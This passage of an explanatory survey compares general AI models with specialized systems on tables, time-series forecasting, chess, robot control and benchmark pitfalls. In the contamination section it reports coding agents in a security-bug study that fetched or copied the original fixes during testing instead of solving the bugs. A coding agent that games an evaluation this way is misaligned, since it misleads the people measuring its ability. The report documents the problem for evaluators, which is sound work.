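where Fₘ₋₁ is the prediction so far, hₘ is a tree fitted to the errors y − Fₘ₋₁(x), and η is the share of each correction that the model applies. The example uses η = 1. Real systems typically use a much smaller value and hundreds of trees, so that no single tree can fit the quirks of a few rows. The usual programs are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

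Trees suit tables because a table's columns often hold different kinds of data, such as amounts in euros, postcodes and yes-or-no answers. Each split in a tree depends only on the order of a column's values, so changing square meters to square feet makes no difference. Trees can also leave out irrelevant columns. A standard neural network adds up weighted values from all the columns, so it is sensitive to their scale and has to learn which ones to ignore.

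Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux tested these explanations in *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (2022). When they replaced the columns with random mixtures of all the columns, neural networks outperformed trees. Part of the trees' lead therefore depended on each column of a real table having a meaning of its own. Trees were also better at fitting abrupt jumps, such as a price that changes at a district boundary. Grinsztajn is now first author of *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on one of the models that have since overtaken trees.

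### How TabPFN learns from invented tables

A boosted-tree program starts each table with no knowledge of any other. TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs, is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it learns in advance how columns tend to relate to one another. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how they made synthetic training tables for a similar model:

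1. Software draws a random network of causes and effects.
2. Random values pass through the network, and each node computes a random function of the nodes that feed into it. Some functions are smooth and others jump.
3. Some nodes become columns, one becomes the target, and the rest stay hidden, like the unrecorded causes behind real data.
4. The software throws away tables whose target is impossible to predict from the columns.

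During training, the model receives a table in which some rows have their target values and others don't. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log q(y | x, D),

where D is the set of labeled rows, x is a row with its target hidden, y is the true target, and q is the probability that the model gives it. The schedule that Cheng and colleagues followed has 550,000 steps with 64 tables each, or about 35 million tables. Every table is a new problem, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. The model has to learn how to draw conclusions from whatever labeled rows it receives.

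In the ideal case, this amounts to Bayesian inference,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, f) p(f | D) df,

where f stands for a process that could have produced the table. Processes that fit the labeled rows well count for more in the prediction. The trained model predicts a real table's missing values in one pass, without changing its weights. It works like few-shot prompting, with the whole training table as the examples.

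Synthetic tables have to resemble real ones. Cheng and colleagues kept the design of an earlier model, TabICLv2, and trained it on better synthetic tables. Its rating on datasets where the target is a number rose from 1,688 to 1,916, which is about two-thirds of TabAbax's total gain over TabICLv2. On datasets where the target is a category, its rating rose by only 12 points. They also warn that discarding unpredictable tables may hurt the model on real data with weak signals, which are common.

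The first TabPFN could handle only 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced version 2, which raised the limits to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification tasks within those limits, version 2 took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. Tree-based models remained the obvious choice for the much larger tables that many companies have. The row limit has since risen a hundredfold.

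### TabArena and the tables where older methods still win

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continually updated test that uses 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. In June 2025, new neural networks and table models did about as well on it as boosted trees or better. The gaps are much wider in the October 2026 standings, which Cheng and colleagues reproduce. The table also includes BeyondArena, a harder set of 142 datasets. Both tests use chess-style ratings but with different starting points, so ratings can't be compared across the two columns. "Tuned" means that software tried many settings and combined the resulting models.

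| Model | Type | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular | Table model (NVIDIA) | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | Table model | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Table model (Prior Labs) | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabFM | Table model (Google) | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network trained on each table | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |

LightGBM is the highest-ranked boosted-tree model on TabArena but places only 25th of 99 entries. By the rating formula used for Codeforces, Kumo Tabular should beat LightGBM on about 96% of TabArena's datasets and 83% of BeyondArena's. The order at the top is less certain because TabArena's margins of error are around 100 points and some models on BeyondArena have estimated scores for datasets they did not complete. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) claims first place on eight benchmarks, and Cheng and colleagues,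 who make a competing model, confirm two of those results.

Table models have also overtaken systems that automatically tune and combine many methods. *TabFM* (2026) reports that Google's model beat one such system, AutoGluon, in 72% of comparisons, although AutoGluon had four hours for each run.

TabArena tests on a random sample of rows, so the test rows resemble the training rows. Real predictions are often harder. A bank has to predict next year's defaults from last year's, which calls for a temporal split. A hospital may use a model trained only on other hospitals' data, which calls for a grouped split. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers such cases, along with very large tables and columns of text.

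In June 2026, researchers compared three table models with eight conventional ones on 142 datasets. Table models were clearly better on half of the datasets and tied on another 20%, while conventional models clearly won on the remaining 42. Only two dataset properties reliably predicted worse results for table models: more than 100,000 training rows and a grouped split. Table models also did worse on temporal datasets, but 57% of those were very large, and the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for size. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops table models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these models' weaknesses.

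Newer table models have narrowed the gap. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that its model ranks above tuned trees and neural networks over the whole benchmark and matches the best of them on grouped and temporal data with up to 100,000 rows. Tuned neural networks still lead on the larger tables. Trees have therefore lost ground to both table models and neural networks, and where table models fail, the best alternative may be a neural network rather than a tree.

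Credit risk shows the same pattern. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with the best boosted trees on 14 datasets about whether borrowers default and seven about how much the lender then loses. TabPFN-3 won on 13 of the default datasets and six of the loss datasets. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, won on the other two, which have 307,511 and 58,862 rows. TabPFN-3's median gain on defaults was small, at about one point of AUROC. A lender whose trees already work may have little reason to switch, especially if it has a lot of data.

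Kumo Tabular and its rivals are data-type foundation models, which generalize across tables but not across kinds of task, so these results do not show that a general model has overtaken tree-based models. The largest Kumo model has 214 million weights, less than a thousandth of K2-Horizon's total.

### A table as text

A user can also paste a table into a general model's prompt, usually as a list such as "size: 30 m²; district: center; rent: $900". The text includes the column names, so even without labeled rows, the model can use facts learned in training, such as that larger flats cost more or that certain blood values are dangerous. A table model that receives only numbers can't use these facts. But text is an inefficient format for numbers. A table with 10,000 rows and 20 columns has 200,000 cells, most of which take more than one token, and the model has to find a weak statistical pattern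 in that long prompt.

This should make general models strongest when labels are scarce or the data are already text, and hospital records can be used to test both cases. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared general models with models trained for the task on free-text notes and on structured records, which list measurements such as heart rate and blood tests over time. A later version added models released up to early 2025. For the structured records, one type of prompt included each measurement's unit and normal range, and worked examples. The table shows AUROC on records from MIMIC-IV, a research database of US hospital patients.

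| Data | Model | Labeled patients used in training | Death in hospital | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Best general model | None | 97.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | 87.6% (o3-mini-high) |
| Notes | GatorTron, a fine-tuned clinical model | Full training set | 91.5% | 76.0% |
| Structured | Best general model | None | 86.0% (GPT-4o) | 73.9% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Structured | Best trained model | 10 | 80.0% (AdaCare) | 70.3% (ConCare) |
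| Structured | Best trained model | Full training set | 94.3% (AdaCare) | 82.5% (LSTM) |
| Structured | CatBoost | Full training set | 71.2% | 61.8% |

On hospital notes, the best general models beat GatorTron, a specialized model trained on clinical text and labeled cases. The comparison somewhat favors the general models, because GatorTron can read only 512 tokens at a time and hospital notes are often longer. The readmission result also conflicts with the much weaker zero-shot predictions that Jiang and colleagues found on NYU Langone's notes. Readmission scores varied greatly between models, and DeepSeek-R1, the best at predicting death, scored only 58.2%. A hospital could not safely assume that a model that predicts one outcome well will also predict another well.

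On structured records, how general models compared with trained models depended on the number of labels. General models were ahead of models trained on ten patients, though by no more than the margin of error, and well behind those trained on the full set. CatBoost did badly even with all the labels. The best of the trained models were neural networks that process measurements in sequence, so CatBoost may have lacked information about how patients changed over time.

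On an easier dataset of COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in China, ten labeled patients were enough for CatBoost to beat GPT-4o. CatBoost scored 99.4% on predicting death, compared with 96.8% for GPT-4o. Its predictions of how long patients would stay were off by an average of 4.1 days, compared with 14.6 for GPT-4o. A model can learn roughly how long patients usually stay in that hospital from even a few labels, but not from medical knowledge alone.

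Zhu and colleagues did not test TabPFN or a similar model, and the general models in their study are now out of date. A newer general model might do better on structured records, but it would have to beat table models, which have also improved.

Language models can be combined with table models. For BeyondArena, Purucker and colleagues used a language model to turn each text entry into 32 numbers that any table method could read. *TabFM-Auto* (2026) describes a more ambitious combination, in which a language-model agent spends up to six hours designing and testing new columns and other changes around the table model TabFM, which still makes the predictions.

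### Forecasting time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a shop's daily sales, and the usual task is to forecast the next values. The simplest serious method, called *seasonal naive*, repeats the last season, so next Monday's forecast is last Monday's sales. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, predicts each value from recent values and recent forecast errors. Both methods, like boosted trees, treat each new series without using anything learned from previous ones.

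Time-series foundation models learn from many series before they forecast a new one. Google's original TimesFM split each series into patches of 32 consecutive values, turned each patch into a vector, much as a language model does with a token, and learned to predict the values that came next. After training on enough series, it could forecast one that wasn't in its training data, because daily cycles, trends and sudden drops look similar in electricity use and web traffic. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) describes the latest version, TimesFM-3, which Google released on August 31, 2026. It has 330 million weights and is the first in the family designed to forecast several related series together.

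Some researchers have tried to reuse language models for time series forecasting. They added layers that converted a series into vectors the language model could process, hoping that its skill with sequences of words would transfer. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Tan, Merrill and colleagues tested three such systems by either removing the language model or replacing it with a single simple layer. Accuracy did not fall, and in most cases it improved. Weights pretrained on text also did no better than weights trained from scratch, even with little training data.

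The added layers were apparently doing the forecasting. This is strong evidence that those systems, which used older language models such as GPT-2, didn't apply what they had learned from text to numbers. A current general model might still improve a forecast by using written information, such as news of a strike that will close the shop.

GIFT-Eval, the standard test of forecasting models, has 97 tasks from seven domains, with measurements taken at intervals from one second to one year. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) splits the GIFT-Eval results into eight categories and divides each model's error by the error of the seasonal naive forecast. The table shows the plain average of these ratios over the eight categories for short-range forecasts.

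| Method | Error (seasonal naive = 1) |
|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Toto 2.0 | 0.64 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.64 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 |
| Repeating the last value | 1.09 |
| Straight-line trend | 1.52 |

The foundation models clearly beat the simple methods but are hard to tell apart. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compared a plain transformer with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and another leading model on GIFT-Eval, and found no significant difference between the plain transformer and any of the three. Clever model design may therefore matter less than the training data.

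Those data are also the main reason to doubt the scores. *Foundation or Formula?* cites a survey of 401 datasets used to test 22 of these models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1% could change the measured error by 8 to 29 percentage points. *Reverso* (2026) notes that one version of Chronos-2 had trained on datasets in GIFT-Eval. TabPFN avoids this problem if it trains only on synthetic tables. It can also forecast a time series if software first turns the series into a table with columns for features such as the weekday and month. On another forecasting test, TabPFN-3.5, which was not specialized for time series, beat an earlier version that was.

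Seasonal naive is also easy to beat. *Chronicle* (2026) gives GIFT-Eval scores for stronger baselines. It uses a measure that covers the whole range of predicted outcomes, so the scores don't match those in the table. Lower scores are better. Auto-ARIMA, which selects its settings automatically, scored 0.912, and two neural networks trained for the task, DeepAR and N-BEATS, scored 0.853 and 0.816. The paper's own model beat all three, although it was also a language model and only about 8% of its training computation went to time series.

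Chronicle is more general than TimesFM across kinds of task, but its results suggest that this generality slightly reduces forecast accuracy. Its forecasts were best when each training example was either text or a time series. Adding a small share of examples that mixed the two improved the model on tasks that required both but made its forecasts slightly worse.

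## Games and robot control

A chess program can train on games it plays against itself. Unlike the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN, these games are real examples of the task, and the rules determine who won. Practice requires only computing time, which gives specialized systems an advantage in games that general models have not overcome. A robot has to move real objects to practice, so data for any one task is scarce, and models trained on many tasks do better than models trained on one.

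### Practice and search in AlphaZero

Game programs also gain strength from search, or working through possible continuations before choosing a move. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 30⁶, or 729 million, ways to play the next three moves on each side. A program doesn't need to check them all, but with more time it can look further ahead and play better without new training.

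DeepMind's AlphaZero combined search with practice. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training loop, which starts from a network with random weights:

1. The network reads a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
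2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. They favor moves with a high probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits.
3. The program counts how often the simulations tried each available move. These shares, π, are the probabilities with which it picks the move it plays.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
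5. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gave a value of 0.2 to a position that it went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term, a sum over the possible moves a, penalizes the network for differing from the search. The third keeps the weights small. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improves by copying it, and the next search starts from better guesses.

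AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at choosing which moves to examine. But the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match does not show which was stronger on hardware of equal cost.

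AlphaZero was general only in its method, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, and its success is often cited as support for Sutton's bitter lesson.

Chess-specific engineering has also regained the lead. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network designed to run very fast inside its search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero's method. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish would score about 77% of the points in a match between them.

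### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind later trained Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari video games and controlling simulated robots and a real robot arm, as well as on text and captioned images (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*). Software turned words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements into tokens, and Gato learned to predict the next word or action.

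Gato learned the simulated tasks by imitating recordings of specialized agents, most of which had learned a single task by reinforcement learning. It did not practice any of the tasks itself. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games. A network of the same size and design, trained only on Atari, did so on 44, so at this size, training on many kinds of tasks made the network considerably worse at Atari.

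Reed and colleagues also tested whether skills transferred, by fine-tuning a smaller version of Gato on four tasks that they had left out of its training:

- On swinging up a pole and on a simulated assembly task, pretraining on everything worked best.
- On a navigation task, pretraining on related tasks alone worked just as well.
- On Atari boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one.

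Pretraining on text and images alone made no difference on the pole task and made results worse on the assembly task. Gato therefore showed that one network could learn hundreds of skills, but not that learning one skill generally helps with learning another. It also depended on specialized systems for most of its training data, so it could not have replaced them.

### Chess without search

A network can also learn chess from an existing engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. These 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The team then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. To play, the transformer scores each legal move and picks the best,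 without looking ahead.

The table shows ratings from a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran between their models and several engines. AlphaZero and Leela each have one network or output for moves and another for values, and the table gives the stronger of each engine's two results without search.

| Player | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2299 | – |
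| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move (source of the labels) | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

Search raised the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points. The transformer learned much of Stockfish's skill, but by the rating formula it would score only about 9% against the version of Stockfish that labeled its data.

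On the chess website Lichess, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. People may resign lost positions that a program would play on, and programs may be better at punishing the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes. The transformer could also make aimless moves in winning positions, so when its top five moves all looked nearly certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them. The transformer is itself a specialist, distilled from another specialist, an engine that was already stronger.

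### Language models at chess

General models play much worse than any of these engines. In 2025 Kaggle, a Google platform for machine-learning contests, launched Game Arena, where general models play one another. According to Chessdom, the models received the game as text, without tools or software to check their moves, and OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later ranked Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top and reported a large improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models. These rankings compare language models only with one another, so they don't measure how well the models would play against people or engines.

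*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 chess games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur human players, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Newer general models may do better, but as of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* stated that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

Many of the failures are illegal moves. AlphaZero receives the board as a grid, and its software sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. A language model often receives only a list of the moves played so far and has to work out where the pieces are. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that a Claude Opus model made legal moves only 8% of the time, but 73% when its prompt listed the legal moves. An AI system wrote this summary, so the figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, tracking the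 board is a large part of the problem, but the model still made illegal moves about a quarter of the time even with the list.

A more capable general model is not always better at chess. Ruoss and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old OpenAI model, had a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. They left out the more capable GPT-4 because it had struggled in earlier tests to finish a game without making an illegal move.

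A program can score chess games, as it can programming contest entries, so reinforcement learning should be able to improve a general model's play. *ChessArena* fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chess and brought its performance close to that of much larger reasoning models. But a language model that writes out its reasoning would still face engines that examine millions of positions a second. Developers also have little reason to compete with these engines, since a general model with access to tools can run one, such as Stockfish.

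General models have better prospects in games that people play by talking. One example is Werewolf, which Google has added to Game Arena. It is a team game in which players work out through conversation who is on which side. An engine has no short list of legal moves to search, and understanding what people say matters more than calculation.

### Pooling data from many robots

Robots cannot practice as quickly as chess programs. To teach Gato to stack a blue block on a green one, Reed and colleagues needed a person to guide the robot arm through the task 500 times, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. At that rate, recording 44 million demonstrations, one for each of AlphaZero's practice games, would take nearly 28 years without a break.

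Broad training helped much more here than it had on Atari. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a model trained from scratch on the 500 demonstrations succeeded in 0.5%. The comparison favors Gato, which had already learned to stack red blocks on blue ones with the same kind of arm and whose fine-tuning included simulated examples of the new task. Still, it suggests that data from related tasks can replace a lot of practice on the new task.

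A *policy* is a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Roboticists call a policy that can do many tasks a *generalist*, but most of these policies only control robots, so they are closer to data-type foundation models than to general models.

In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded attempts by 22 kinds of robot. To combine the datasets, they converted actions into seven numbers describing the movement of the robot's hand and gripper. The data still matched only roughly, because cameras stood in different places and the same numbers could move two robots differently.

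RT-1-X and RT-2-X are two policies trained on data from nine kinds of robot arm. RT-1-X has 35 million weights, while RT-2-X has 55 billion and started from a model pretrained on text and images from the web. On four of five small datasets, RT-1-X beat the model built by the laboratory that supplied the data. The table shows success rates on tasks with large datasets, which give a specialized model more to learn from.

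| Robot and test site | Laboratory's own model | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google Robot, Google | – | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1-X, which had the same small design as RT-1 but was trained on pooled data from many robots, did worse than the single-dataset RT-1 on all three tests because it lacked the capacity to learn from so many robots at once. RT-2-X avoided this problem but clearly beat RT-1 only at Stanford, even though it was about 1,500 times as large. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulated kitchen test with 300 tasks, also found that high-capacity models learned better from large, varied datasets.

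Pooling helped more clearly when a robot needed a skill found only in another robot's data. On such tasks, the Google Robot succeeded 27.3% of the time with RT-2, whose robot data came only from the Google Robot, and 75.8% with RT-2-X, a model of the same size trained on pooled data. When O'Neill and colleagues removed the WidowX dataset that contained those skills, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%. Web pretraining also mattered, as a smaller version of RT-2-X scored 44.4% with it and 0% without it. But pooling did not help with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%, probably because both models had already learned what they needed from web images.

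### The Toyota study

Robot experiments are easy to bias because a small change in lighting or object position can decide whether an attempt succeeds. The Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to prevent such bias in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compared multitask policies with policies each trained from scratch on a single task. The team trained the multitask policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 of its own tasks as well as public data.

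The study included 1,800 real-world trials, usually 50 for each policy on each task and condition. The people running the trials did not know which policy controlled the robot, and the order was random. Before each trial, they matched the scene to a reference picture laid over the camera image, so every policy faced nearly the same starting position.

The results depended on whether the multitask policy had further training on the task:

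- **Without fine-tuning**, on tasks from its pretraining data, it was significantly worse than the single-task policy in three of eight real-world comparisons and not clearly different in the other five.
- **With fine-tuning**, it was better overall, both on those tasks and on new ones.

The multitask policy did not overtake the specialists when used off the shelf, but it did when compared on equal data. The team later found that it had scaled the pretraining data incorrectly, which may have hurt the policy's performance without fine-tuning.

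The benefit of broad training was greatest when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks, the fine-tuned multitask policy did significantly better than single-task policies on three under normal conditions and on ten under altered conditions. It also needed less data. On a new task, setting a breakfast table, it used 15% of the demonstrations and outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them, which never completed the task. The statistical tests do not account for random variation between training runs, so retraining could change some of the individual results.

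### When specialists win at robot control

Specialists still do well when they can practice enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), policies that practiced a single task did slightly better on average at the tasks they had practiced than policies that practiced many. But training 16 specialists took 2.9 times as many updates as training one policy on all 16 tasks to a similar level of improvement. *FIERCE* (2026) notes that π0.7, a generalist policy from the company Physical Intelligence, reportedly matches specialized policies on selected tasks. On this evidence, the reason to specialize may be to get a smaller, faster policy rather than a more capable one.

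Simulation makes it much easier to give robots large amounts of practice, which brings robot control closer to chess. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained ten specialists to handle one object each with a robot hand, using 8,192 simulated environments at a time. The specialists succeeded about 94% of the time on average, while a single generalist policy for all ten objects succeeded 68.3% of the time. This 26-point gap overstates the benefit of specializing, because the specialists also received exact information about the simulated scene, while the generalist had only the kind of sensor data a real robot would have. The generalist learned from the specialists' successful attempts and did better than a policy that practiced with all ten objects from the start, which succeeded 56.0% of the time.

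Specialists therefore tend to do better when they can easily get nearly unlimited data for their own task, as in chess, while broad training helps more when each task has little data and data from one task is useful for others. The Toyota results fit this explanation, since extra pretraining data helped most when the team had few demonstrations of the new task. Better simulators could give specialists the advantage in more kinds of robot work, but only if skills learned in simulation also work on real robots.

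## Why comparisons mislead

A general model can win a comparison because the test questions were in its training data, or lose because the specialized model's developers tuned their own system for months and tested the general model with a single prompt. Faults like these recur in nearly every field, but most leave signs that a reader can look for.

### Contamination

Contamination usually favors general models, because they train on much of the public web, including many tests. OpenAI checked for it in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems on which o3 had beaten o1. The problems come from public code, so the original fixes are online too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced details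 of some problems or fixes that they could hardly have guessed. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced parts of a problem's description and the exact change to the code when given only the problem's identifier.

A model may also have trained on examples of a task without seeing the test itself, so some scores reported as "zero-shot" are not zero-shot. *Task Contamination* (2023) examined the training data of Vicuna, an early chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, and found 33 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on that task. Alpaca, a similar chatbot whose training data had no such examples, scored only 3.1% higher.

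Contamination favors a specialized model when its fine-tuning data overlap with the test. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the developers would notice nothing wrong, because the loss would fall and the test score would rise as if the model had really improved.

Developers can search their own training data for overlap with test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they need questions written after the developers collected it.

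Answers can also leak during the test. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study that tested coding agents on 112 real security bugs. One agent with web access fetched the original fix within its first four tool calls, and another found a related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. Evaluators can detect this kind of leak by checking logs of what each agent opened.

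### Unequal elicitation

In the same study, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. A specialized product usually has such instructions built in, while researchers often give a general model only the question, which tends to favor the specialized product. The choice of prompt can also hurt specialized models, and fixed prompts probably hurt two of the translation models at WMT26.

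Small disadvantages can add up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give the example of nine choices, such as the model's tier, reasoning mode and tools, that each leave a system with 95% of its ability. If the losses are independent, the system keeps

0.95⁹ ≈ 63%.

This is only an illustration, because real settings interact. Readers often can't check the settings, because only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off.

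When researchers report their methods, a reader can compare how many prompts, worked examples and tools they tried with each system. A stronger check is to let the losing system's developers try to raise its score.

### Unequal task data

Specialized models have usually trained on examples of the task. If the general model has not, the comparison can't separate the benefit of specialization from that of the examples. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* that a model restricted to one narrow field can be more reliable there than a general one. Their example, Mini-Enedina, has 37.5 million weights and analyzes how machine shafts bend and weaken under load. They trained it from scratch on 60,000 synthetic problems with solutions computed by software. Its answers to 6,000 held-out problems all had the right structure and passed an automatic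 check of their numbers.

The experiment shows that a tiny model can learn a narrow task, but it does not show that specialization beats generality. It did not include a general model fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems, a comparison that Leitão Filho and colleagues call a priority for future work. Without it, readers can't tell whether the narrow training helped or whether the solved problems would have helped a more broadly trained model just as much. The test problems also came from the same generator as the training problems, and no engineer assessed the answers.

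A general model does not always do better when both it and the specialized model are fine-tuned. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports fine-tuning the general Qwen3-8B and a fitness model of the same size for topics in professional exams. The fitness model did better on every topic, with a lead of about 12% on designing exercise programs.

In medicine, controlled comparisons more often remove the specialist's lead, as they did for many of the model pairs Jeong and colleagues tested. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models from the same Llama family, and the medical one did worse on both tests of medical jargon. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), general models initially averaged an AUROC of 50.4% on a set of chest X-rays, which is about chance level.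 Fine-tuning raised that to 84.5%, close to the best medical model's score. On unfamiliar types of scan, general models scored slightly higher than medical models given the same fine-tuning, but the difference could be due to chance.

Sometimes no suitable training data exist for the control. For these cases, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) proposes giving every model a little practice on the test's own questions. The model first practices on one question with a known answer. It then answers each of the others repeatedly, and each attempt earns a reward if it matches the model's most common answer to that question, so the method needs only one known answer.

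A test of this method in mathematics compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After practice on the task, that lead nearly vanished, which suggests that most of it came from familiarity with the task. A version distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, so the method does not simply make all models equal. The method requires access to a model's weights, so it cannot be used on most frontier models.

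### Outdated opponents

Many studies test general models that are already out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

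Few papers give the date of testing, so most of the dates behind these figures are estimates. Among the 746 papers that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may take more care to use current models, so the typical gap could be anywhere between the two figures. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

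The delay is longest in some of the most rigorous medical research. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured how long after the release of the newest model it named each study was published. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Among randomized trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer had discontinued, and half did not specify the version. Trials of current model families were no further behind than other studies of those families, which suggests that slow research is not the main reason, though there were only 22 such trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through.

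Comparing a new system with an outdated one makes the new one look better than it is. This favors the specialist when the general model is old, and it favors the general model when the specialist is old, as when Shifa and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much older specialized models BioBERT and ClinicalBERT. The quickest way to check for this problem is to compare the two systems' release dates.

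### Biased judges and one-sided questions

Language models used as judges tend to favor their own answers, and learned translation metrics overrate systems that use similar metrics to choose their output. Biased grading can therefore help either the general model or the specialized system. Evaluators can check how much the result depends on the judge by repeating the grading with an unrelated judge and having people rate a sample.

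The source of the questions can also favor one side, which may partly explain why the two OpenEvidence studies disagreed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, compares the company's own coding product, Cortex Code, with rivals on 65 changes that Snowflake engineers had made to the company's software. Among the four setups that used the same Claude model, an unreleased mode of Cortex Code solved the most tasks in three tries, 62 of 65, at the lowest cost.

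Using the same model was a good control, and contamination is unlikely because most of the code is private. However, Snowflake also uses these tasks to develop Cortex Code, so the result is useful to its engineers but may not hold at another company. Researchers who can't find a neutral source can take questions from both sides' users and report each set of results separately.

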